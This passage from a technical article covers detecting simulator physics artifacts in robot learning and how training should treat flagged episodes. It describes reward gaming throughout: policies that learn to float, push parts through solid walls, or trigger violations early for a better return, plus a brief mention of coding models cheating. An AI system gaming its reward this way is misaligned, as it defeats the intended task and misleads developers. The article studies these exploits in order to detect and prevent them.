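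Some overshoot is normal in MuJoCo, which treats joint limits as soft, like contacts. The earlier estimate for a landing applies, with joint speed in place of impact speed. A joint that hits its limit at 5 radians per second with a 20-millisecond time constant overshoots by about 5 × 0.02 / 2.718 = 0.037 radians, or 2 degrees. Limits that should be hard can also fail. In *Simulation disrespecting joint limits*, another thread on the forum, an Isaac Sim user reports that some joints in a 24-joint robot push others past their limits when in certain positions. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* notes that limits on ball-and-socket joints may not work correctly at some angles if the link's centre-of-mass frame differs from the link's own frame.

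Robot simulators usually store a chain of links as joint angles, so its joints cannot separate. If the links form a closed loop, as in many car suspensions, the solver has to hold the last joint together with forces. Closed loops therefore need their own residual, which is the distance between the two points that this joint should keep together. In *Closed-Loop Kinematic Joints Cause Instability in Isaac Sim*, a user describes a four-wheeled robot with such a suspension that flew away after slight impacts, and also when a policy changed its actions rapidly. NVIDIA notes that closed loops often need more than the default 60 steps per second. A loop that opens by several millimetres just before the robot takes off points to the suspension as the cause, which a speed check alone would not reveal.

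Friction has a limit that depends on how hard the surfaces press together. If fₙ is the force perpendicular to the surface, fₜ the friction force along it and μ the coefficient of friction, then

|fₜ| ≤ μfₙ.

The forces that satisfy this rule form a cone around the perpendicular, called the friction cone, and the residual is |fₜ| − μfₙ when that is positive. If a 0.5 kg object hangs at rest between two fingers with μ = 0.5, friction must supply 4.9 newtons to support it, so each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the logged normal force is only 1 newton per finger, friction can support just 1 newton of the weight, and something unphysical is holding up the rest.

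The friction-cone check needs the force at each contact separately. If a log merges all contacts between two bodies, it adds forces from surfaces at different angles, and the sum can fall outside the cone even when every contact obeys it. Some engines may also limit friction separately in two perpendicular directions, which allows up to √2 times the correct maximum, or 41% too much. The friction coefficient must also be realistic. *LIMMT* (Guan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) varies floor friction between 0.3 and 2.0 during training. A sideways push that relies on a coefficient of 2.0 satisfies the simulator's cone but would slip on most real floors.

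Ordinary contacts can push but not pull, so a contact force that pulls two bodies together is a violation unless the robot has a suction cup, a magnet or something similar. The check needs the force's direction to detect this. Isaac Lab's contact function uses only the force's magnitude, so it can't distinguish a 20-newton pull from a 20-newton push.

### Objects stuck to an open gripper

Simulated objects sometimes hang from a gripper after it opens. Zhou and colleagues checked RoboLab episodes for this with a rule that needs no force data. The rule flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them within 2 seconds. In one flagged episode, a plate rises 10 cm with a single finger. In another, a drill hangs from a finger beyond the edge of the table.

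The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, or 3.7%. The researchers checked 20 of the flagged clips by eye, and in 10 of them the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, or roughly 50 to 130 of the flagged episodes. The rule could also flag a valid episode, such as one where a mug hangs from an open finger by its handle. Testing the friction cone on the flagged episodes might separate these false alarms from real errors, because a handle rests on top of the finger and presses down on it, while a plate stuck to the side of a finger has little to hold it up.

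Dropping all the flagged episodes raised one robot-control model's success rate from 28.1% to 29.2% and another's from 8.8% to 9.1%. Zhou and colleagues have not fixed the cause, which is different from the cause of the flying cans.

### Filtering the motions a robot learns to copy

Many humanoid robots learn by copying recorded human movements, and the reward measures how closely the robot follows the recording. If a tracking error makes the recorded person float above the floor, the robot earns more reward by exploiting any simulator fault that keeps it in the air. Checking the recordings before training removes that incentive.

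In LIMMT, Guan and colleagues replay each recorded motion on a simulated humanoid. They discard it if it lasts less than 0.5 seconds or if a joint's speed exceeds the hardware limit by more than 0.05 radians per second. Every remaining motion starts with 100 points and loses some for each of six faults:

score = 100 − Σ (weight × size of the fault).

The researchers keep motions that score at least 90. To choose the weights, they removed the worst 10% of motions by each measure in turn and trained a policy on the rest. The table shows how performance changed. The last column gives each weight multiplied by the fault size the researchers list beside it.

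| Fault | Change after filtering | Weight | Points lost at the listed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating | +2.6 | 24.19 | 10.0 |
| Foot sliding | +1.0 | 1.70 | 10.0 |
| Ground penetration | −0.2 | 216.62 | 10.8 |
| Jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | −0.6 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Joint speed over the limit | −2.8 | 44.22 | 1.0 |
| Self-collision | −3.0 | 0.17 | 1.0 |

The raw weights are hard to compare because the faults have different units, but the last column shows that floating, foot sliding and ground penetration can each carry a large enough penalty to reject a motion, while the other three faults hardly matter. Guan and colleagues conclude that violent motions are useful for training, so the score should not penalize them much. They also call the effect of self-collision negligible, which doesn't fit the −3.0 in their table.

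The filter alone seems to help only slightly. On AMASS, a large collection of motion recordings, it raised one training system's success rate from 94.2% to 95.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. It mattered more when the researchers trained on only 3% of the motions, chosen for variety and difficulty. Without the filter, success in that setting fell from 95.6% to 91.1%, because selecting unusual motions also selects broken ones.

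Higher-scoring motions were not always better for training. Guan and colleagues sorted the motions by score and trained on one tenth at a time. The seventh tenth from the top gave the highest success rate, 96.3%, compared with 94.6% for the top tenth and 92.2% for the bottom tenth. The researchers suggest that motions with near-perfect scores are often slow or static.

A motion with one serious fault can also get a high combined score if it has no other faults. The penalty for floating is 24.19 points times the share of frames in which the robot is continuously in the air, so a motion can float for 41% of its frames and still score 90. For training episodes, each measure should have its own limit and flag, because a policy may learn to exploit a single fault.

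## Setting thresholds that spare legitimate fast motion

Each measure needs a limit above which the check flags the episode. If the limit is too low, the check flags jumps and throws along with the exploits, and training that discards flagged episodes will produce a robot that avoids fast motion. Fast motion seems worth protecting. When Guan and colleagues cut their motion recordings to 3% of the original set, slightly favoring motions with high joint speeds and accelerations raised the trained policy's success rate from 94.6% to 95.6%. That gain is about as large as the spread between training runs, so it is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with their finding that removing the fastest motions hurt performance.

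### The procedure

1. Derive the limit from physics or the hardware wherever such a bound exists.
2. Where none exists, calibrate the limit on a reference set, which is a collection of trusted episodes that includes jumps, landings, throws and strikes.
3. Test the finished limits on other legitimate episodes that played no part in setting them.

Even a bound from physics needs a tolerance for numerical error, which the engineer has to measure.

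| Measure | Where the limit comes from | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speed and torque | Motor data sheet | Overshoot by the solver |
| Energy residual | Zero | Integration error |
| Momentum in flight | No change except from gravity | Drift for this robot |
| Overlap during an impact | Impact speed | Depth in drop tests |
| Overlap at rest or in a grip | Reference set | Depth under the largest load |
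| Sudden acceleration | Reference set | Peaks in strikes and landings |

The tolerance has to account for noise in the logged data. Many training programs add sensor noise to the policy's observations, and a residual computed from noisy values never falls to the level of rounding error. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael reject a fixed threshold on their residuals because a fault would have to exceed the noise to be detected. The simplest remedy is to compute the measures from the simulator's true state.

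### A limit that grows with impact speed

In an engine with soft contact, no single overlap limit can spare a hard landing and still catch smaller overlaps that are errors. If a robot jumps off a bench and lands at 3 m/s, its feet sink 22 mm into the floor, according to the impact-depth formula vT/e with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. A 10 mm limit would flag this legitimate landing but miss a finger that sinks 3 mm into a cup and stays there for two seconds. A 25 mm limit would spare the landing but also miss the false overlap that threw cans out of baskets in RoboTwin, which was typically 21.5 mm.

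A limit that depends on speed does:

limit = allowance + c × vT/e.

Here v is the highest speed at which the two surfaces approached each other in the last 0.2 seconds, and c is a safety factor. With an allowance of 1 mm and c = 1.5, the limit for the landing is 34 mm, so the landing passes. Once the finger's grip is steady, v falls to zero and the limit drops to 1 mm, so the check flags the 3 mm overlap. The 0.2-second window is ten time constants long, after which the remaining overlap from a 3 m/s landing is 0.03 mm in the simple model.

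| Case | Depth | Fixed limit of 10 mm | Scaled limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing at 3 m/s | 22 mm | False alarm | 34 mm, passes |
| Finger in a cup for 2 s | 3 mm | Missed | 1 mm, flagged |
| False contact of a can at 0.2 m/s | 21.5 mm | Flagged | 2.2 mm, flagged |

The last row uses the hard-contact version of the formula, in which the distance the can travels in one step replaces vT/e.

The penetration allowance has to cover the heaviest legitimate load, because a soft contact sinks further under a larger force. An engineer can measure this depth by having the robot stand still with its full payload and then squeeze a rigid block as hard as its motors allow. If a full-strength grip alone sinks 3 mm, the finger in the example is sinking only as far as the simulator's contact settings allow, and those settings need to be stiffer.

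Second, a policy can raise its own limit. A foot that taps the floor hard five times a second keeps v high, so the limit never falls back to 1 mm. A separate limit on the sum of depth beyond the allowance multiplied by time closes this gap.

### Building the reference set

A reference set should contain the fastest and most violent motions the robot may legitimately make, because calm episodes don't show where the limit has to be. For a walking robot, that means jumps, hard landings, falls and recoveries from pushes; for an arm, throws, strikes, dropped objects and jammed insertions. The set should also contain the flailing of an untrained policy, since a check calibrated only on skilled motion would flag much of early training. Masses, friction and step length should vary over the same ranges as in training.

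Success is a poor test of whether an episode belongs in the set used to choose the limit. On RoboTwin's can task, Zhou and colleagues found artifacts in 24% of LingBot-VA's successful episodes and 30% of the scripted demonstrations. A limit set at the 99th percentile of such episodes would fall among the artifacts, so most of them would pass the check.

Someone has to watch the episodes with the highest values of each measure and remove only those whose recordings show something unphysical, such as an object that moves before anything touches it. Removing episodes just because their values are high would lower the threshold until it flagged the legitimate fast motions the set was meant to protect.

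Calibrating on the training episodes themselves has a different flaw. A rule that rejects the worst 10% will reject 10% of a batch even when every episode is legitimate, and it will pass at least half the exploits in a batch where 20% are exploits.

### From steps to episodes

A limit that legitimate motion rarely exceeds at any one step can still be useless over an episode. Let p be the chance that one legitimate step exceeds the limit. If the steps were independent, an episode of n steps would raise a false alarm with probability

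1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a false-alarm rate of 1% in an episode of 1,000 steps, the probability p of a false alarm at each step must be 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.00001. The common rule of flagging anything more than three standard deviations above the mean gives a p of 0.00135 for normally distributed values, so 74% of legitimate episodes would contain at least one alarm.

A percentile that works well as a speed cap can be a poor threshold for flagging implausible motion. In *DiscoDemo*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to generate demonstrations for other policies to copy. They capped the commanded speed of each joint at the 95th percentile of its speed in human-guided demonstrations. This cap only makes the arm a little slower than the person was at their fastest. If the same value were used as a flagging threshold, it would by definition flag 5% of the readings from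 the human-guided demonstrations. At their 20 readings per second, a ten-second demonstration would average ten alarms per joint.

Steps within an episode are not independent, because a hard landing stays above a limit for several steps in a row. If alarms come in bursts of 20 steps, a 1% false-alarm rate per episode allows a per-step rate p of 1 in 5,000. The burst length is seldom known, so it is better to use one number per episode, such as the highest value. With 999 reference episodes, the engineer sorts their highest values and sets the limit at the tenth largest. A new legitimate episode of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of exceeding the limit is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

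Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found the same dependence when they compared simulators. They cut each system's trajectories into 32 consecutive blocks and tested whether the residuals were larger in the suspect simulator than in the reference. Blocks from one trajectory resemble each other, so the test raised false alarms more often than its nominal rate. A version that treated each whole trajectory as one observation kept to that rate.

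A permutation test can compare a new policy with the reference set even when no single episode is bad enough to flag. Suppose the energy residual is higher in all seven new episodes than in any of seven reference episodes. If the two groups were alike, this would happen on average once in 3,432 comparisons, because there are 3,432 ways to choose 7 episodes from 14.

Running several checks raises more false alarms than running one. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael correct for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the total within 1%, ten checks would each get 0.1%. This is stricter than necessary if the same hard landing tends to set off several checks, but it still keeps the total within the limit.

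### How much a clean test proves

If 300 held-out reference episodes produce no alarms, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is under 1%. If the true rate were r, the chance of no alarms in 300 independent episodes would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is 0.99% and smaller when r is higher. Supporting a rate under 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without an alarm. In a training run of 10 million legitimate episodes, a 1% limit allows up to 100,000 false alarms, while a 0.1% limit allows up to 10,000.

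The 300 episodes must also be independent, and different seeds do not guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues simulated 500 of the LIBERO benchmark's stored starting states from each of its four groups of tasks, with no policy acting. Two groups had no artifacts, so 300 episodes drawn from them would have given a perfect result. In a third group, LIBERO-Object, all 500 states had objects embedded in the floor. The states within a scene differ only in the objects' horizontal positions, so the depth is the same in each, and 300 episodes from one scene give little more evidence about its floor than one episode.

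The held-out episodes should come from different scenes than the calibration episodes, and preferably from different policies. If someone changes a limit after seeing the held-out results, those episodes have become part of the calibration, and the next test needs new ones.

### Why most flags can be false

When exploits are rare, most of a check's flags can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. The table shows the results for 100,000 episodes, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, though recall is hard to estimate.

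| Share of episodes with an exploit | Exploits flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 800 | 96% |

The check is the same in all three rows. Early in a run, when an exploit is still a rare accident, a reviewer has to look at about twelve flagged episodes to find one real exploit. Precision becomes excellent only after the policy has learned the exploit. Reaching even 50% precision in the first row would require a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, and confirming that rate would require more than 3,000 clean reference episodes.

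A check's precision depends on the share of bad episodes in the data, so a precision figure means little unless that share is reported too. A vendor or a paper can report 96% precision for a check that would have 8% precision in someone else's training run, where bad episodes are rarer.

### SimuGuard's three stages

A check can spare legitimate fast motion mostly through the design of its rule rather than the value of its threshold. SimuGuard detects objects that start to move abruptly at a contact, then tests two legitimate explanations for the motion. It uses the same thresholds for every task.

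| Stage | An event stays on the list if | Legitimate motion that the stage removes |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden motion | The object touched something within 40 ms, exceeds 0.5 m/s, and changes velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step | Carrying, steady pushing, smooth throws |
| Gravity | Its peak speed in the next 0.1 s is over 1.5 times the free-fall speed for the height it dropped | Objects dropped into a bin |
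| Carrier | That peak is at least 1.5 times the speed of any body that touched both the object and the robot | Objects inside a basket that the robot shoves |

The first stage does not flag a smooth throw because the hand builds up speed gradually. An arm that accelerates a ball to 5 m/s over 0.2 seconds adds 0.1 m/s per step, less than a third of the threshold.

The second stage compares speeds with a fall because no fixed speed limit can separate legitimate falls from simulation errors. In five of the 13 hard contact scenes that Zhou and colleagues ran, a body slid off its support and fell until it exceeded 40 m/s, about twice the speed of the flying can, in every engine they tried. The ratio of these bodies' speeds to free-fall speed is about 1. SimuGuard flagged only the scene in which PhysX threw the light cube. The free-fall calculation uses a minimum speed of 0.05 m/s to avoid dividing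 by zero when an object hasn't dropped.

The third stage covers objects that the robot moves through another body. When the robot's base pushes a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves at the basket's speed, and neither gravity nor a hand on the bread explains that motion. The tool finds every body that touched both the bread and the robot in the 40 milliseconds before the event, and compares the bread's speed with that of the fastest one.

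The gravity stage removes most of the flagged events. On a RoboTwin task in which the robot drops bottles into a dustbin, the first stage flagged 20 events in 10 episodes, and the gravity stage removed all of them. In a second run of eight other tasks, it cut 169 events to 22, and the carrier stage cut those to 17. On 60 episodes from six further tasks, the tool's results matched human ratings in 58 cases with the gravity stage and 39 without it.

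The same rules would need changes for robots that hit things. A springy ball can leave a heavy racket at up to twice the racket's speed, which exceeds the carrier limit of 1.5. The recorder also stores the velocity of each body's centre of mass, which is lower than the speed of a swinging racket's head. For such a task, the limit should use the speed at the contact point and a factor slightly above 2. A thrown ball that rebounds from a wall would probably also stay on the list, since its speed comes from neither a fall nor a body that the robot is touching. Comparing the ball's speed before and after the bounce would remove it, because a fixed wall can't return a ball faster than it arrived.

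Changing the step length affects these thresholds too. SimuGuard scales the velocity threshold with the step, so at 2 milliseconds it is 0.175 m/s. This keeps the permitted acceleration constant, which is right for a smooth push. But a hard impact can change an object's velocity by the same amount in one step of either length, so the shorter step makes the first stage more sensitive to impacts. Changing the step length is therefore a reason to rerun the reference set.

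### Its precision on three benchmarks

On the can task, which Zhou and colleagues studied most, five robotics engineers watched 40 clips of flagged events without knowing where the clips came from. They judged 37 physically implausible, a precision of 92.5%. With only 40 clips, the true figure could be from about 80% to 98%. The engineers also watched 20 clips chosen to be difficult, including the fastest object motion in episodes without a flag, and judged none implausible. Such clips are good candidates for a reference set.

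One of the researchers reviewed 100 episodes that the same thresholds had flagged on each of two other benchmarks. Precision was 26% on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo.

Precision dropped largely because artifacts were rarer on RoboLab. SimuGuard flagged 37 of 90 episodes on the can task, so at 92.5% precision, roughly 38% of all episodes contained a real artifact. On RoboLab it flagged 764 of 4,800 episodes, and 26% of those contained a real artifact, or about 4% of all episodes. The rest of the drop comes from a higher false-alarm rate, roughly 12% of clean episodes on RoboLab compared with 5% on the can task. Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, precision on RoboLab would have been only about 46%.

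Sorting flags by type helps more than moving one threshold. On RoboDojo, the reviewer found a real artifact in only 8 of the 62 flagged episodes with contacts shallower than 3 mm, but in 24 of the 38 with deeper contacts. Keeping only the deeper ones raises precision from 30% to 65% but misses 29% of the real cases. For the benchmark's 416 flagged episodes, a reviewer would check about 137 clips to find 89 artifacts, instead of 416 clips to find 125. This is reasonable for estimating how often a simulator produces artifacts, but bad for catching a new exploit, which may well begin with shallow contacts.

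On RoboLab, it would be better to exclude two specific sources of flags, a shelf rack that slides on the table and a fruit that starts the episode overlapping its plate. Together they accounted for 35% of all flagged events, but only 1 of the 39 reviewed flags of these types was a real artifact, so excluding them would remove almost none of the artifacts. Each exclusion should name the exact pair of bodies and the circumstances, because a policy could otherwise learn to exploit whatever the check ignores.

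### Joining peak and duration

Brief, violent contacts and weaker, sustained ones can both be worth flagging, but a single force limit usually catches only one kind. Park and colleagues set two limits on the contact force between the robot and its surroundings. They discard an episode if the force exceeds 50 newtons at any step or stays above 20 newtons for three consecutive control steps (150 milliseconds). They exclude contacts between the fingers and the object, since the robot can't grasp anything without them.

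The rule for putting pegs into holes also separates force by direction. A correct insertion slides along the wall of the hole and produces sideways force, whereas a jammed peg pushes along its own axis. The rule ignores the first 15 newtons of sideways force and the first 5 newtons along the axis, then discards the episode if the remainder exceeds 15 newtons. The limit is therefore 30 newtons for a purely sideways push and 20 newtons for a purely axial one.

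The filter is strict. Among successful episodes from policies trained without a penalty for such contacts, only 31% passed on a task with a banana and a bowl, and 24% on one of the peg tasks. Most of these contacts are presumably possible on a real robot, since the filter is meant to remove undesirable force, not to detect broken physics. A plausibility check can use the same form of rule, but its numbers should be recalibrated.

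Combining a force limit with a minimum duration still leaves gaps. A 19-newton force lasting 20 seconds passes with an impulse of 380 newton-seconds, while a 21-newton force lasting 150 milliseconds fails with an impulse of about 3. Adding an impulse limit would catch the long, weak push. A contact that alternates between 25 and 15 newtons at every control step also passes, because it never stays above 20 newtons for three steps in a row. Counting how many of the last ten steps exceeded 20 newtons, consecutive or not, would catch this contact.

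The simulator in this work takes six physics steps per control step. Anyone who adopts the rule should compare the highest force in those six steps with the 50-newton limit, and the average force over them with the 20-newton limit.

### Alarms just after a reset

Many flags at the start of an episode have nothing to do with the policy. The clearest case is LIBERO, where 650 starting states contain embedded objects. The most deeply embedded, a bottle of salad dressing, shoots up at 1.38 m/s, lands within 0.3 seconds, and is at rest when the policy takes over at 0.75 seconds. SimuGuard's gravity stage can't exempt this motion because the bottle moves up before it falls.

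These alarms are technically correct, since the overlap is real and the simulator did launch the bottle. But they would be misleading as evidence about the policy, and the launches barely affected the results. Zhou and colleagues found that the policy succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began with a launch and in 94.8% of the others.

Ignoring the first half second is a safe remedy in LIBERO, where the policy can't act during that time. In most reinforcement learning it can, so it could exploit an unchecked period at the start of every episode. If a robot starts with its feet 20 mm inside the floor, the push that frees them adds energy at every reset, and a policy can learn to brace its legs and use that energy to jump higher.

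It is better to keep the check running and give early flags a separate label. To find out whether the policy is responsible, the engineer can run the simulation from the same starting state with the robot holding still. If the object still jumps, the starting state is at fault, and the engineer can fix it by raising the object by the depth of the overlap or letting the scene settle before the episode begins. If the object jumps only when the policy acts, the flag should be treated like any other.

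Some early alarms are errors in the check itself. When a simulator resets one of its parallel environments, the robot moves from where it fell to its starting pose between two log entries. If that move is 2 metres and the entries are 4 milliseconds apart, a check that computes speed from the change in position would report 500 m/s. The program must therefore clear every stored position, running maximum and time window at each reset. It must also clear the history of recent contacts, because SimuGuard's first stage checks what an object touched in the last 40 milliseconds and could otherwise identify a contact from the previous episode as the cause.

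## Deciding what to do with a flagged episode

When a check flags an episode, the training program can end the episode at the violation, discard it, give its return less weight, or replace its return with a penalty. An engineer can also repair the simulator. The choice can matter as much as the quality of the check, because some responses let the policy drift towards an exploit even when the check catches nearly every case.

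The usual training methods for robots, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), compare each episode's return with a baseline, which is roughly the average return. They make an episode's actions more probable if its return is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. (PPO estimates a separate baseline for each state, but a single average is enough to show the effect.) The way a response to a flag changes the policy therefore depends on where it puts the episode's return relative to the baseline.

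| Response | What the learning algorithm receives |
|---|---|
| End the episode | The rewards up to the violation and none after it |
| Discard it | Nothing |
| Weight the return down | The return times a factor between 0 and 1 |
| Replace the return | A fixed low value |
| Repair the simulator | The return that the same behaviour earns under corrected physics |

### An exploit worth 10 and honest behaviour worth 1

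Suppose a policy has only two behaviours, an exploit with a return of 10 and honest behaviour with a return of 1. It chooses the exploit with probability q. The check flags an exploit with probability p, and we assume for now that it never flags honest behaviour.

If the program discards flagged episodes and uses the mean of the rest as the baseline b, a share 1 − p of the exploits survives, and each survivor beats the baseline by 10 − b. Each honest episode falls short of the baseline by b − 1, which also shifts the policy towards the exploit, because making one behaviour less probable makes the other more probable. The expected push towards the exploit is proportional to

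(1 − p)(10 − b) + (b − 1).

Since b lies between 1 and 10, this is positive for every p below 1. Discarding slows the drift but does not reverse it. Working out b and substituting it gives

push = 9(1 − p) / (1 − pq).

If the policy chooses the exploit half the time, a check that catches 90% of exploits cuts the push from 9 to 1.6, and one that catches 99% cuts it to 0.18. Checks help less as the policy chooses the exploit more often. When it does so 99% of the time, the check that catches 90% leaves a push of 8.3, close to the 9 it would be with no check.

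This is because a discarded episode, like one with an exactly average return, has no effect on the update. The average is above 1, so a discarded exploit is treated more favorably than an honest episode. Many PPO programs also rescale each batch so that the differences from the baseline have a standard deviation of 1, which magnifies the remaining differences. With this rescaling, and with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, discarding slows the drift by only a little over 40%.

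Discarding flagged episodes works much better when the episodes are demonstrations that another policy will copy. Park and colleagues use their force filter this way in DiscoDemo. If 20% of the demonstrations contain an exploit and the check removes 90% of those, about 2.4% of the remaining demonstrations contain one. Plain copying doesn't give these remaining exploits extra weight for their high return.

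Replacing the return can reverse the drift. If a flagged episode receives the value c, the exploit is worth 10(1 − p) + cp on average, and the baseline cancels out. The exploit becomes worse than honest behaviour when

p > 9 / (10 − c).

The check has to catch more than 90% of exploits when c = 0, and more than 45% when c = −10.

Reducing the weight of flagged episodes is an intermediate option. If an exploit returns 10 and the intended behaviour returns 1, multiplying flagged returns by 0.1 lowers the exploit's return to 1 when the check catches every case, so the exploit never becomes worse than the intended behaviour. Only a factor below 0.1 could reverse the drift towards the exploit, and an engineer can't choose that factor without knowing roughly how much more the exploit returns.

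### What a large penalty costs

It would be easy to conclude that the penalty should be enormous, but false alarms then become expensive. If the check flags 5% of honest episodes and each receives −10, the honest return falls from 1 to

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45.

| A flagged return becomes | Share of exploits to catch, without false alarms | Honest return with 5% false alarms | Share of exploits to catch then |
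|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 90% | 0.95 | over 90.5% |
| −10 | over 45% | 0.45 | over 48% |
| −100 | over 8% | −4.05 | over 13% |

If the check is good enough, the honest behaviour still beats the exploit in every row, but the penalty can make a third behaviour better than both. Suppose the robot can also walk slowly, for a return of 0.5, and the check never flags this. With a penalty of −10, slow walking beats the fast gait, which averages 0.45, so the policy learns to walk slowly. The fast gait wins only if its false-alarm rate is below 4.5%, or below 0.5% with a penalty of −100.

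A sensible penalty is therefore only slightly larger than the minimum needed to deter exploits at the check's recall. If the check catches 80% of exploits, a value of −2 is enough to make exploiting the worse choice, and a 5% false-alarm rate leaves the average honest return at 0.85.

Penalties also favour versions of the exploit that the check tends to miss. With c = −10, a version that the check catches 60% of the time is worth −2, but one that it catches 30% of the time is worth 4, still far more than honest behaviour. Developers who train coding models have the same worry about penalising cheating. Discarding flagged episodes has this weakness too, because the exploits that remain in the training data are the ones the check missed.

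### When ending the episode becomes an escape

Ending an episode at the violation saves computing time and stops the robot from collecting reward in an impossible state. It also limits the harm from false alarms. If reward arrives evenly and false alarms come at random moments, a wrongly flagged episode loses about half its return on average. Wrongly flagging 5% of valid episodes therefore lowers their average return only from 1 to 0.975.

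Ending an episode at the first violation works when rewards are positive. Many tasks, however, give a negative reward at every step to encourage speed. Suppose the robot receives −1 per control step until it reaches a goal, with a limit of 500 steps. An untrained policy almost never reaches the goal, so its typical return is −500. If the robot accidentally slams a joint past its limit at step 10, the check ends the episode with a return of −10, by far the best in the batch. The algorithm makes that action more probable, and the policy learns to commit the violation as early as possible.

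A penalty at the violation closes this escape if it exceeds everything the robot could lose by continuing. With a discount factor of 0.99, each later reward counts 1% less than the one before, so an endless series of −1 rewards adds up to

−1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100.

A penalty of −110 would remove the robot's incentive to escape, but −10 would be too small. An engineer could instead add a constant that makes every reward positive, but the robot would then earn more by taking longer, which defeats the purpose of the step cost.

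Another option is to treat the violation like a time limit. When an episode reaches a time limit, training code usually adds an estimate of the return the robot would have earned by continuing, so that the cutoff itself neither penalizes nor rewards the robot. After a violation, that estimate may be far too high. A peg halfway through a wall is close to its goal, and if every such episode ends there, there are no later rewards to correct the estimate.

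Negative returns also cause problems for the other ways of handling a flagged episode. Multiplying a return of −50 by 0.1 raises it to −5, so weighting rewards the violation. Replacing the return with 0 is even worse when all episodes without violations score below zero. The replacement value must be lower than what valid episodes earn at that stage of training, which may be −500 early on. A program can adjust the value as training progresses by setting it relative to a low percentile of recent unflagged returns.

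Ending the episode also doesn't remove reward that the robot has already received. If a peg passes through the side of a socket and reaches its goal in a single control step, the program may assign the success bonus before it ends the episode. To prevent this, the check has to run before the program assigns that step's reward.

### The comparison in IndustReal

In IndustReal, Tang and colleagues used a peg-insertion task to compare discarding episodes with weighting them. They computed the greatest overlap between the peg and the hole in each episode and used it in four ways during training.

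| Training rule | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Ignore the overlap | 40% or less |
| Discard episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap | 40% or less |
| Multiply the return by 1 − tanh(depth / scale) | 40% or less |
| Discard above 1 mm and weight the rest | 84.9 to 87.6% |

The factor 1 − tanh(depth / scale) equals 1 when there is no overlap and falls smoothly towards 0 as the overlap deepens. The researchers tested each policy with 5 random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They computed success rates both over all episodes and under increasingly strict limits on overlap, down to 0.5 mm. The first three rules failed at both ends of this range, while the combined rule did well throughout. Every version kept the paper's two other training methods: a reward based on the distance between the peg's surface and its target, and a curriculum that starts some episodes with the peg partly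 inserted.

Surprisingly, the policy trained under the first rule stayed at 40% success or less even when the researchers counted every success, however deep the overlap. A policy that had simply learned to push pegs through solid material would have scored well on that count, so the overlaps seem to have interfered with learning in general as well as offering an exploit.

The two-behaviour example explains part of why discarding alone fails, since the policy isn't penalised for what it did in a discarded episode. The 1 mm limit is nearly twice the gap between peg and hole, so an episode with 0.9 mm of overlap can contain an impossible insertion and still keep its full return. Weighting instead reduces the return as overlap increases. With a scale of 1 mm, an episode with 0.9 mm of overlap would keep 28% of its return, and one with 0.1 mm would keep 90%. Discarding may also have left too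 little useful data early in training, when a clumsy policy probably jams the peg into the socket in many of the episodes where the two touch.

The example does not explain why weighting alone failed. By its logic, adding the 1 mm cutoff should have made things slightly worse, because the cutoff removes the episodes that push the policy hardest away from deep overlap. That strong push may itself have been harmful. Under weighting alone, a promising attempt that ended in a deep overlap received almost no return, which may have taught the policy to stay away from the hole. With the cutoff, those attempts had no effect, and the weighting favoured the cleaner insertions among the rest. This explanation fits all four results, but the experiment doesn't test it.

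Another weakness is that the comparison may include only one trained policy per rule, since the 5 seeds seem to apply to the test trials. Training runs can differ a lot by chance. A gap of more than 40 points is probably too large to be luck alone, but the same combination may not win on a different task. The real robot fully inserted the pegs in 46 of 60 trials, but it used policies trained by the complete method, so those trials do not isolate the effect of the overlap rule.

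### What AutoMate kept

*AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 100 pairs of parts and kept the combined rule, but applied it at every timestep instead of once per episode. It weights each step's reward by the overlap at that step and leaves out of the calculation any step whose overlap is above the threshold.

The per-step rule penalizes long episodes less than the per-episode rule, because one bad step no longer spoils hundreds of good ones. However, it can still reward a robot for pushing a part through a solid wall. Suppose a peg cuts through the wall of a socket at step 40, then rests in its goal position without overlap from step 45. Under the per-episode rule, the overlap counts against the whole return. Under the per-step rule, the robot loses a few steps of reward but keeps all later rewards, including the success bonus. A deep overlap should therefore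 also cancel later rewards under the per-step rule, at least until the part is clear of the socket again.

Tang and colleagues also repaired the AutoMate parts. Most of the original 3D models overlapped slightly even when correctly assembled, so no policy could have assembled them without a violation, and a strict check would have discarded successful episodes along with the exploits. They placed each pair in its assembled position and moved the plug's surface points inwards to leave a 0.5 mm gap all round. They corrected some thin or hollow parts by hand.

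The overlap rule was not enough to solve the larger set of tasks. The AutoMate researchers' version of the IndustReal method succeeded 38% of the time on average over the 100 assemblies. AutoMate reached 82% by also rewarding the robot for following demonstration paths, which the researchers made by taking the parts apart in simulation and reversing the motion. Both methods used the overlap rule, so this difference is not evidence for or against it.

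### When the policy is not to blame

All of these responses can do harm when the simulator causes a violation that the policy did not seek. On RoboTwin's can task, where PhysX often ejected correctly placed cans, 37 of 90 LingBot-VA episodes contained an artifact. Suppose a training program gave each of these a return of −10 and each of the others a return of 1. Placing the can would be worth

(53 × 1 − 37 × 10) / 90 = −3.5,

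and a policy that left the can on the table, for a return of 0, would do better. The penalty would teach the robot to avoid baskets.

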